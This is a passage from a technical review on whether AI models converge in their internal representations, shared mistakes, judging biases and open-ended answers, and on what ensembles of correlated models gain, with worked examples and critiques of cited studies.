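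Scientific models allow a test of convergence on data that contain less human culture. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and Gomez-Bombarelli, 2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins that take different kinds of input. Their representations were significantly aligned, and they grew more alike as the models' performance improved. Shared human stories could not explain this alignment, but shared methods could, since many such models learn from the same family of approximate quantum calculations.

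Models of scientific data don't always agree either. Schnaus and colleagues tried to match representations in several fields without being told which items were paired. Representations from two sizes of one model of atomic forces matched almost perfectly, with a ranking error of 0.001. Matching images of tumour tissue to brain scans of the same patients did no better than chance, although that test had only 123 pairs. The two kinds of image may share little information, which would limit convergence according to the co-occurrence argument.

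### Do better models look more like brains?

If capable systems converge because they model the same world, human brains might resemble them too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain activity measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen.

In 22 of the studies, researchers gave a person and a model the same material, such as a story. They fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to the person's brain responses and tested its predictions on new material. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is called the brain score. A high score shows that the model's vectors contain information about the brain's responses, but it doesn't show that the two have the same geometry.

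Several of the studies found higher scores for larger models, and in one the score rose with the logarithm of model size. But larger models usually have longer vectors, so the linear map has more inputs. When Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and vector length, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, came close to the highest score, and that further gains in predicting text didn't raise the score.

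López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports a link between capability and similarity to the brain. Controlling for vector length makes that conclusion doubtful for model size, but training may still contribute. The evidence on training for more tasks is also mixed. One study of 25 models found that training them to follow instructions raised brain scores by 6 percent on average, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for size.

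Multimodal models, which learn from both pictures and text, might match brains better because people also learn from several senses. A fair test has to consider what each model receives, since a model given only a film's dialogue can't predict viewers' responses to the scenery. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) compared multimodal models with vision models, language models and linear combinations of the two, using recordings from electrodes in the brains of people watching films. The multimodal models predicted activity better at an average of 141 of 1,090 sites, or 13 percent.

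### The same picture from two different networks

The strongest argument against convergence is that good performance may not imply any particular internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Each neuron also has a value at every point, so researchers can display those values as a picture too.

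Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the software bred variations of them. One lineage produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs were practically identical, but the networks' internal structures were very different. In the evolved network, parts of the picture had their own controls, so changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense for a face.

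Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one idea, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces also affect things that should be independent. The researchers suggest that the same disorder in large models may harm generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning.

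The experiment proves that two networks can produce the same outputs on practically every possible input and still differ internally. It can't show how common this problem is in large models. A network that draws one skull doesn't have to perform many tasks, and that requirement is one of the main reasons to expect large models to converge. The two networks also came from very different searches, and the evolved one benefited from many human choices. Two large models trained by gradient descent might both be fractured, perhaps even in similar ways. The result is therefore a better argument against assuming that converged representations are good than against convergence itself.

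### Similar representations, different reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for a similar gap in real language models. They gave 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's vectors at the last token of each problem, before the model began to answer.

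If models converge because they understand the world correctly, they should be most alike on problems they can solve. Among the 14 smaller models, the opposite was true overall. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584). But the result varied by subject:

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
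|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Popular misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so the models that succeed must work alike, while other subjects have several. They also found that models spread their attention more widely over the text of hard problems, which could make the models' vectors more alike. Both explanations came after the results and need separate tests.

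The CKA values are hard to interpret. With about 200 problems and 3,000 neurons, two unrelated networks whose activity varied evenly would score about 0.94. Neighbour overlap avoids this fault, so the overall pattern is probably real. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered alike (0.906), but this finding is less secure because the number of problems in each group varied from pair to pair, and CKA rises when there are fewer problems. The measure of difficulty is also questionable, since the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights scored 51 percent, below the 55 percent of the version with 1.5 billion. Some models may have lost marks for the format of their answers.

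The comparison with untrained models weakens the convergence claim more. Networks with random weights had a neighbour overlap of 0.592, while trained ones had 0.435. Untrained networks probably agree because each roughly preserves which questions share words. Using shuffled items as a baseline, as Gröger and colleagues recommend, would not correct for this agreement, because it comes from the matched inputs, not chance. Studies that compare language models on the same text therefore need untrained networks as a second baseline.

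Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models process the question similarly, then diverge in how they answer it. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with such a sharp fall. All the measurements come from one position in the question, so they don't cover the steps a model writes out while solving a problem.

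In a final test, a classifier trained on one model's vectors was right 66 percent of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it, but a gain of only three percentage points over guessing the more common outcome suggests there was little shared information to remove.

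The study gives reasons to doubt that models with similar representations reason similarly, though it doesn't measure reasoning directly. Its advice to combine models that behave differently on the task is still sound, because a low CKA score between models may have little to do with whether they make different mistakes.

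## Testing whether different models give the same answers and make the same mistakes

Researchers can test whether two models make the same mistakes by giving both the same questions and comparing the answers. They don't need access to either model's internals. The hard part is deciding how much agreement to expect from models whose mistakes are independent.

Accurate models agree because they are right, so a study of shared mistakes has to focus on the errors. It also needs a null model, which is an explicit estimate of how much independent models would agree. For example, if two models are each right on 80 percent of questions and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) and both be wrong on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so their results should match, as both right or both wrong, on 68 percent.

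### Counting shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. As a baseline, they assumed that when a model gets a question wrong, it picks among the wrong options at random.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 (mostly ten options) | 14,042 (four options) |
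| Same wrong option when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the chance level | 100% | 97.5% |

On Hugging Face, pairs of models from the same company agreed more often by about 7 percentage points, and pairs with the same architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the fitted trend gives 74 percent. The same increase in accuracy adds only 5 points on Hugging Face. One HELM pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

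Goel and colleagues measured similarity differently. They started from error consistency, an older score that counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and adjusts for chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This score treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their own version, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts only identical answers. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that waver between the same two options count as similar even if their top choices differ. For questions with m options, the expected agreement is

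p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. If both are 0.8 and there are four options, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.74 would then give a CAPA of (0.74 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.25.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. This trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem enough to avoid the trend.

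More recent models also share wrong answers. On a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Part of the trend with accuracy could arise without any convergence. If an answer key were wrong on 2 of 100 questions, two flawless models would be marked wrong on those two and give the same answer to each, so their agreement when both err would be 100 percent. Agreement would also be high if accurate models failed only on trick questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that neither their measure nor CAPA accounts for some wrong answers being nearly right or some questions being harder than others.

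### When one model grades another

Developers often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive, but mistakes that the two models share distort the grades. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers as the answer key. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models.

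To see why, suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60, including 55 of the judge's 80. The weaker model also misses 15 of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong. If it gives the judge's wrong answer to 9 of those 15 (60 percent, the HELM average), it scores 55 + 9 = 64, four points too high. A stronger model is right on 90 questions, including 78 of the judge's 80, and repeats 5 of the judge's errors. It scores 78 + 5 = 83, seven points too low, because it loses marks wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. The real 30-point gap between the models shrinks to 19.

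Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted (an average correlation of 0.84). Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and statistically significant for every judge. For example, a large model from the Qwen family accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent, against 41 percent for the smaller Qwen model). These correlations don't establish that similarity causes the favourable marks. To test that, researchers would have to make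 a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

### Forecasts and estimates

Multiple-choice tests limit how models can be wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) instead asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs.

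Some models may have seen the outcomes during training, so Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, about a quarter of the total. The average correlation hardly changed, going from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro compares these figures with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters, and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

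That conclusion is too strong, because both errors contain the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and never talk to each other. Their forecasts scatter around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen. The variance of each error is then 0.04 from the forecaster's own scatter plus 0.25 from the outcome. Since they share only the outcome, their errors correlate at

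0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

which is higher than for any pair in the study. A fairer test would compare forecasts separately for the events that happened and those that didn't, or would calculate the same correlation for people who answered the same questions.

Other results do suggest a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their mean squared errors were 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the combined forecast of the people on Metaculus, the site the questions came from. So the models' error can't all be due to chance in the outcomes. However, the human forecasters could follow the news, while the models saw only each question's title and some background.

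Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. People's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but this could be entirely because forecasts become more accurate as the outcome approaches. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured. Across five subject areas, human biases already resembled the models' biases before the launch (a correlation of 0.87). This suggests that the models learned the biases from human writing, but five subject areas are too few to establish it.

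Firmer evidence comes from questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 models correlated at 0.83 on average. A few questions with enormous answers inflated that figure, and methods that limit their influence gave 0.64 to 0.67. The correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers also removed the general tendency for errors to depend on the size of the true answer. Errors were not clearly more similar within a model family than between families.

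### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the null models behind these findings. The usual null models treat all questions as equally hard, so AI models can appear linked just because some questions are harder for all of them.

The two independent models described earlier, each 80 percent accurate, would match on more than 68 percent of questions if some questions were easier than others for both models. If both always answer the easy half of the questions correctly and each has a 60 percent chance on every other question, each is still right on 80 percent overall. They match on all of the easy questions and 52 percent of the hard ones (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 76 percent in total. Error consistency would be (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, although neither model's result on any question depends on the other's.

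The same problem affects the choice among wrong options. If all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, two independent models that both err will choose the same one a third of the time. If one option draws three quarters of the wrong answers and the others an eighth each, the models will agree 59 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²). That is almost exactly the average Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

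Jo and colleagues allow for both effects with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing the option if it is correct or avoiding it if it is wrong. This lets the method also identify which wrong options are tempting. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and correlated what remained.

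When they assumed every item was equally difficult, models on both leaderboards appeared strongly correlated. The correlations fell substantially when they estimated difficulty from the data, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had judged difficulty to be unimportant because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But they still calculated expected agreement from each model's average over all questions, so a mixture of easy and hard questions could raise the score, as in the example above.

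This doesn't prove that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues also showed that a null model can explain away any correlation if it is flexible enough to have a separate type of question for every possible pattern of successes and failures across the models. A question's type then fully determines which models answer it correctly, so there is no correlation left to explain. Researchers therefore have to decide for themselves which kinds of agreement count as expected, because they can't determine this from the data.

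### How a uniform group hides its uniformity

Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers can also hide mistakes the models share. Ten copies of one model that is right on 80 of 100 questions will all get the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Difficulty estimates based on these results will rate the 80 as very easy and the 20 as almost impossible. The copies then agree exactly as often as expected from those ratings, so their excess agreement is zero. Adding a different model that solves 10 of the 20 would show that those 10 can be solved and that the copies share a weakness.

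Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the remaining correlations looked like noise, but correlations appeared as they added models from other companies. They repeated the test with 57 programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests seemed independent when analysed alone, but seemed correlated once the researchers added other kinds of program.

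The HELM models may therefore be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be too uniform for the method to show whether they are. The Hugging Face models were more varied, and their result was clearer. They formed two groups that matched who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture remains among them.

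One solution is to measure difficulty without using the models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli grouped the pairs by how much people disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within the groups. Shuffling preserved the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the models' errors. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 after shuffling.

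Difficulty for people explained little of the agreement. It may differ from difficulty for models, and three broad levels of human disagreement are a crude measure. But the errors also suggest that the models share a tendency to overuse the label "contradiction". When all nine models were wrong, they chose it about half the time, though it was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of the sentence pairs.

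### Whether the cause matters

If a user relies on one model to catch another's mistakes, a shared failure does the same harm whether the cause is a hard question or similar training, but the remedy differs. If all available models miss a question because it is hard, replacing one with an equally able model from another company probably won't help, and the user needs a better model or a human expert. If they miss it because their training data is similar, a model trained on different data might answer correctly.

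Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of false claims that two models both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20 percent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent of false claims. If the less correlated models each accept 23 percent, the figure is back at 9.9 percent.

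The study compared 15 models with public weights, using simple classifiers called probes to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. Yet pairs from different families shared errors on 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, pairs from different families shared errors slightly more often than pairs from the same family (8.9 against 8.4 percent). Choosing a second model from another company is therefore an unreliable way to avoid shared mistakes, and the second model's accuracy can matter as much as its origin.

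### Questions with no right answer

For open-ended requests, such as for a poem or a product name, researchers measure how similar the responses are, because there are no wrong answers to count. They again need a null model.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that allow considerable random variation. They then converted the answers into vectors with a text-embedding model and calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors.

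The researchers reported that answers to the same request were similar both within one model and across different models. When one model answered a request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, even used some of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the best-known example, the researchers asked for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

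Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the clusters, the comparison and the proposed remedy. They asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and reanalysed some of the original answers. The two clusters had appeared in a chart that reduced long vectors to two dimensions. In the new data, such a chart kept only 25 to 41 percent of the variation, and three clustering methods applied to the fuller data all found more than two clusters.

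Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI model label what each answer compared time to, and some answers made several comparisons. Of the 750 new answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river and 13.6 percent to a weaver. In 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2 percent used the river and 3.3 percent used weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the corrected figures show less variety, since one idea appearing in four fifths of the answers is a greater concentration than two equally common ideas. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so this example exaggerates the general pattern.

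The more serious objection is that two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61 percent of all pairs of answers to the same request in the original study. That is still two to three times the rate for different ideas, but the excess is much smaller than the original comparison implied.

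Another of the original measurements had no null model. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. That number could be as low as 1 if each model had its own distinct style, and would be about 22 if nothing distinguished the models. Nobody knows what it would be for 25 human writers.

Neither study includes human answers to the same requests. People might use the old metaphor "time is a river" as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid volunteers but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Without reliable human answers for comparison, these results show that models are repetitive, but not that they are more repetitive than people.

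Jiang and colleagues proposed changing how models are trained, after trying one alternative way of sampling answers that left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one method is weak evidence that others would fail, and that rewording the request did increase measured variety. A more cautious revision of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the clusters as "visually prominent regions", says that the unrelated requests are not a matched baseline, and presents training as one of several remedies.

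Models that answer open-ended requests similarly don't necessarily make similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests with the mistakes those models made on ten benchmarks. At equal accuracy, pairs of models whose open-ended answers differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as other pairs (a correlation of −0.02, with a confidence interval of −0.11 to 0.07).

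Similarity in how the answers were put together was a better guide to shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou measured it by how much two texts shrink when a program compresses them together instead of separately, after correcting for length and for which characters they contain. Pairs that were less similar by this measure shared somewhat fewer mistakes (−0.15, or −0.22 with differences in meaning held constant). The link is modest, but it suggests that the wording of open-ended answers may be more useful than their ideas for predicting shared mistakes.

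### A checklist for claims that models are too alike

1. **Say what is alike.** Separate answers, mistakes and ideas. For mistakes, report how often both models are wrong as well as how often they choose the same wrong answer.
2. **Have enough shared mistakes.** Strong models leave few errors to compare. In one comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), two models were both wrong on only 12 questions, too few to establish that their agreement exceeded chance.
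3. **Check the answer key.** The study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5 percent of its items as possible errors in the key, then confirmed that removing them made little difference.
4. **Rotate the answer options.** Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest shared pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. It depended on a single small model, so repeat the analysis without each model in turn.
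5. **Allow for difficulty and tempting options.** Choose several reasonable null models before seeing the results, and report what each one shows. Tieman and Markou, for example, estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the models outside the pair they were testing.
6. **Vary the group of models.** Include different developers and designs, and remove near-copies. Where possible, take difficulty from human answers, because a uniform group can't reveal a weakness that all its members share.
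7. **Remove what the errors share by definition.** Two forecasts of the same event share its outcome, and two estimates of the same quantity share its true value.
8. **Use contradictions where there is no answer key.** Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller or larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check gives only a minimum, since it misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong side.
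9. **Compare open-ended answers fairly.** Use human answers to the same request, and measure how similar two answers are when their ideas differ.

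## Calculating what disagreement between models is worth

If researchers know how often models err together, they can calculate how much more accurate a group of models is than a single one. The calculation is exact when a program averages numerical predictions. The accuracy of a majority vote is harder to predict because it depends on more than the correlation between pairs of models.

### What averaging gains

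Suppose three models predict 4, 6 and 11, and the true value is 6. Their average is 7, so the ensemble (the group whose outputs are combined) has a squared error of 1. The models' individual squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. The difference of 8.67 equals the spread of the predictions, which is their average squared distance from 7, or (9 + 1 + 16) / 3.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that this is always true. If f₁ to fₙ are the predictions, f̄ is their average and y is the true value, then

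(f̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

They called the last term the ambiguity, and the equation is known as the ambiguity decomposition. To derive it, write each model's error as the ensemble's error plus the model's distance from the ensemble:

fᵢ − y = (f̄ − y) + (fᵢ − f̄)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (f̄ − y)² + (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − y)(fᵢ − f̄). The differences fᵢ − f̄ sum to zero, so the last term disappears when we average over all the models. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the decomposition.

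The ensemble's squared error is therefore never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, but it can be larger than the best member's. In the example, the second model was exactly right, and averaging gave a worse answer.

Engineers can measure the spread without knowing the true value. Since the ensemble's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as the spread. If the spread is 8.67, for example, the average is at least 8.67. A spread of zero doesn't show whether the models are accurate, because three models that all predict 11 agree perfectly even though each is wrong by 5.

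### How many models a correlated group is worth

The decomposition describes predictions that already exist. To estimate what more models would add, suppose that each of n models has errors that average zero, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives

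variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With independent models, m of them would give σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 3 models count as | 10 models count as | No number of models counts as more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

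The limit in the last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.6, going from three models to ten adds little, while lowering the correlation to 0.2 would make the ten equivalent to more than twice as many independent models. Kohli's nine judges, whose errors correlated at 0.39, are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

The errors of Spiro's three forecasters had correlations of about 0.78, so the three count as only 1.2 independent forecasters, although some of that correlation arises because their errors are measured against the same outcome. When this effective number is low, averaging won't remove much of the total error, but we can't tell why from the number alone.

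A formula in *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) separates the causes for events that happen with probability p:

expected squared error = p(1 − p) + bias² + (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The first term is the randomness in the outcome itself. The second is the systematic error that all the models share, and r now refers only to the errors that remain. Adding models reduces only the third term. If every model overestimates by 10 percentage points, the average of a thousand models does too.

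### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) describes when a majority vote is more accurate than one voter. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, and that each voter independently has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy approaches zero as the group grows.

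With p = 0.8, a majority of three independent voters is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 percent of the time. The table compares them with two groups of dependent voters who are also individually right 80 percent of the time. In the "copying" group, all the voters repeat one shared source on a quarter of the questions and are independent on the rest. In the "hard questions" group, each voter is right 90 percent of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40 percent of the time on the others.

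| Voters | Independent | Copying | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 87.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 90.7% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 84.9% |
| Very many | 100% | 95% | 80% |

The errors of any two voters correlate at 0.25 in both dependent groups, yet a very large vote is right 95 percent of the time in one group and 80 percent in the other. On the hard questions, most voters are usually wrong, so adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. When voters find the same questions hard, the jury theorem requires them to be right more than half the time on each question, not just on average. The effective number depends only on correlations between pairs, so it is a poor guide to how accurate a vote will be.

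Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) proved a more general limit in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, no measure of disagreement alone can determine how much a group gains over its average member. The gain also depends on what the correct answers are, and it can be negative. On the hard questions in the table, for example, a single voter is right 40 percent of the time, but a vote of three is right only 35 percent of the time.

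### When forcing models apart backfires

Increasing the disagreement between an ensemble's members lowers its error only if the members' average error rises by less than the spread does. Suppose an engineer changes the three predictions in the first example from 4, 6 and 11 to 2, 6 and 16. The spread quadruples, from 8.67 to 34.67, but the members' average error rises from 9.67 to 38.67. The ensemble's error, which is the average error minus the spread, therefore grows from 1 to 4.

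Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on different parts of a set of 200 examples so that the networks would disagree. Withholding 40 examples from each network gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other versions of the experiment, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

Wood and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between three quantities. For squared error and several other losses, they proved that

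expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the datasets a model might have learned from, and variance is how much its predictions change from one dataset to another. The result holds only when the method of combining predictions suits the loss, such as the ordinary average for squared error. Diversity is always subtracted from the error, but changing the models to increase it usually changes their bias and variance too. In one experiment with handwritten digits, small networks were more diverse than large ones, but the ensemble of large networks was better because its members had lower bias and variance.

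Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested the trade-off with 574 ensembles of three or four networks, nearly all of them image classifiers. They added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement between members, and compared the results with ordinary ensembles, whose members differ only because of the randomness in training.

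| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding disagreement | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in another 29% |
| Penalising disagreement | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles | As good or better in 74% of 149 ensembles |

Large networks are usually right and confident, which leaves little room for useful disagreement. If three networks each give the correct class a probability of 99 percent, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less sure. If one drops to 60 percent, the average falls to 86 percent. Ideally, training would add disagreement only where the networks are wrong, but those cases aren't known in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have been right on most of the images where training added the most disagreement. Large networks that predict numbers could still benefit from disagreement,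 because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

They also built more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks, so they could add variety without making any network worse. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those that mixed designs did slightly better. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly the same predictions.

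A test with language models had a similar result. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) selected teams of three from 11 models with 7 to 9 billion weights and combined their answers on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Random teams averaged 71.9 percent, teams selected only for accuracy averaged 74.7 percent, and teams selected for both accuracy and differences in errors and preferences averaged 75.5 percent. The gain from variety was small, at 0.8 points compared with 2.8 from accuracy, but it required no retraining.

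### What the Hong–Page theorem proves

Two results are often used to argue that groups need variety in general. One is a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

In Hong and Page's model, a problem solver starts from a proposed solution and improves it until stuck. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. Hong and Page assume that no single solver always finds the best solution, but that for every solution short of the best, at least one solver in the population can improve it. They conclude that a large enough group chosen at random from a big enough pool will do better than an equally large group of the pool's best solvers.

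A large random group almost certainly includes every kind of solver, so it never gets stuck before reaching the best solution. The proof relies on the big pool containing many copies of the single best solver. These copies fill the other group, and they all get stuck in the same places. Suppose one coding model can repair every kind of bug except timing errors, and another can repair only timing errors. A hundred copies of the first model will never fix a timing error, but a group that includes both models will fix every bug.

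In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem as trivial and argued that it doesn't support the claims people base on it about real groups. Her criticism is persuasive, because the theorem compares a complete set of skills with one skill repeated. That comparison does apply to an engineer who runs ten identical copies of a model. But the theorem assumes that the available models don't all share a blind spot, and a shared blind spot is the main worry about convergence. It also assumes that solvers always recognise a better solution, whereas a group of AI models often can't tell which of two answers is right. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that AI systems generally need variety.

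### Programs that fail together

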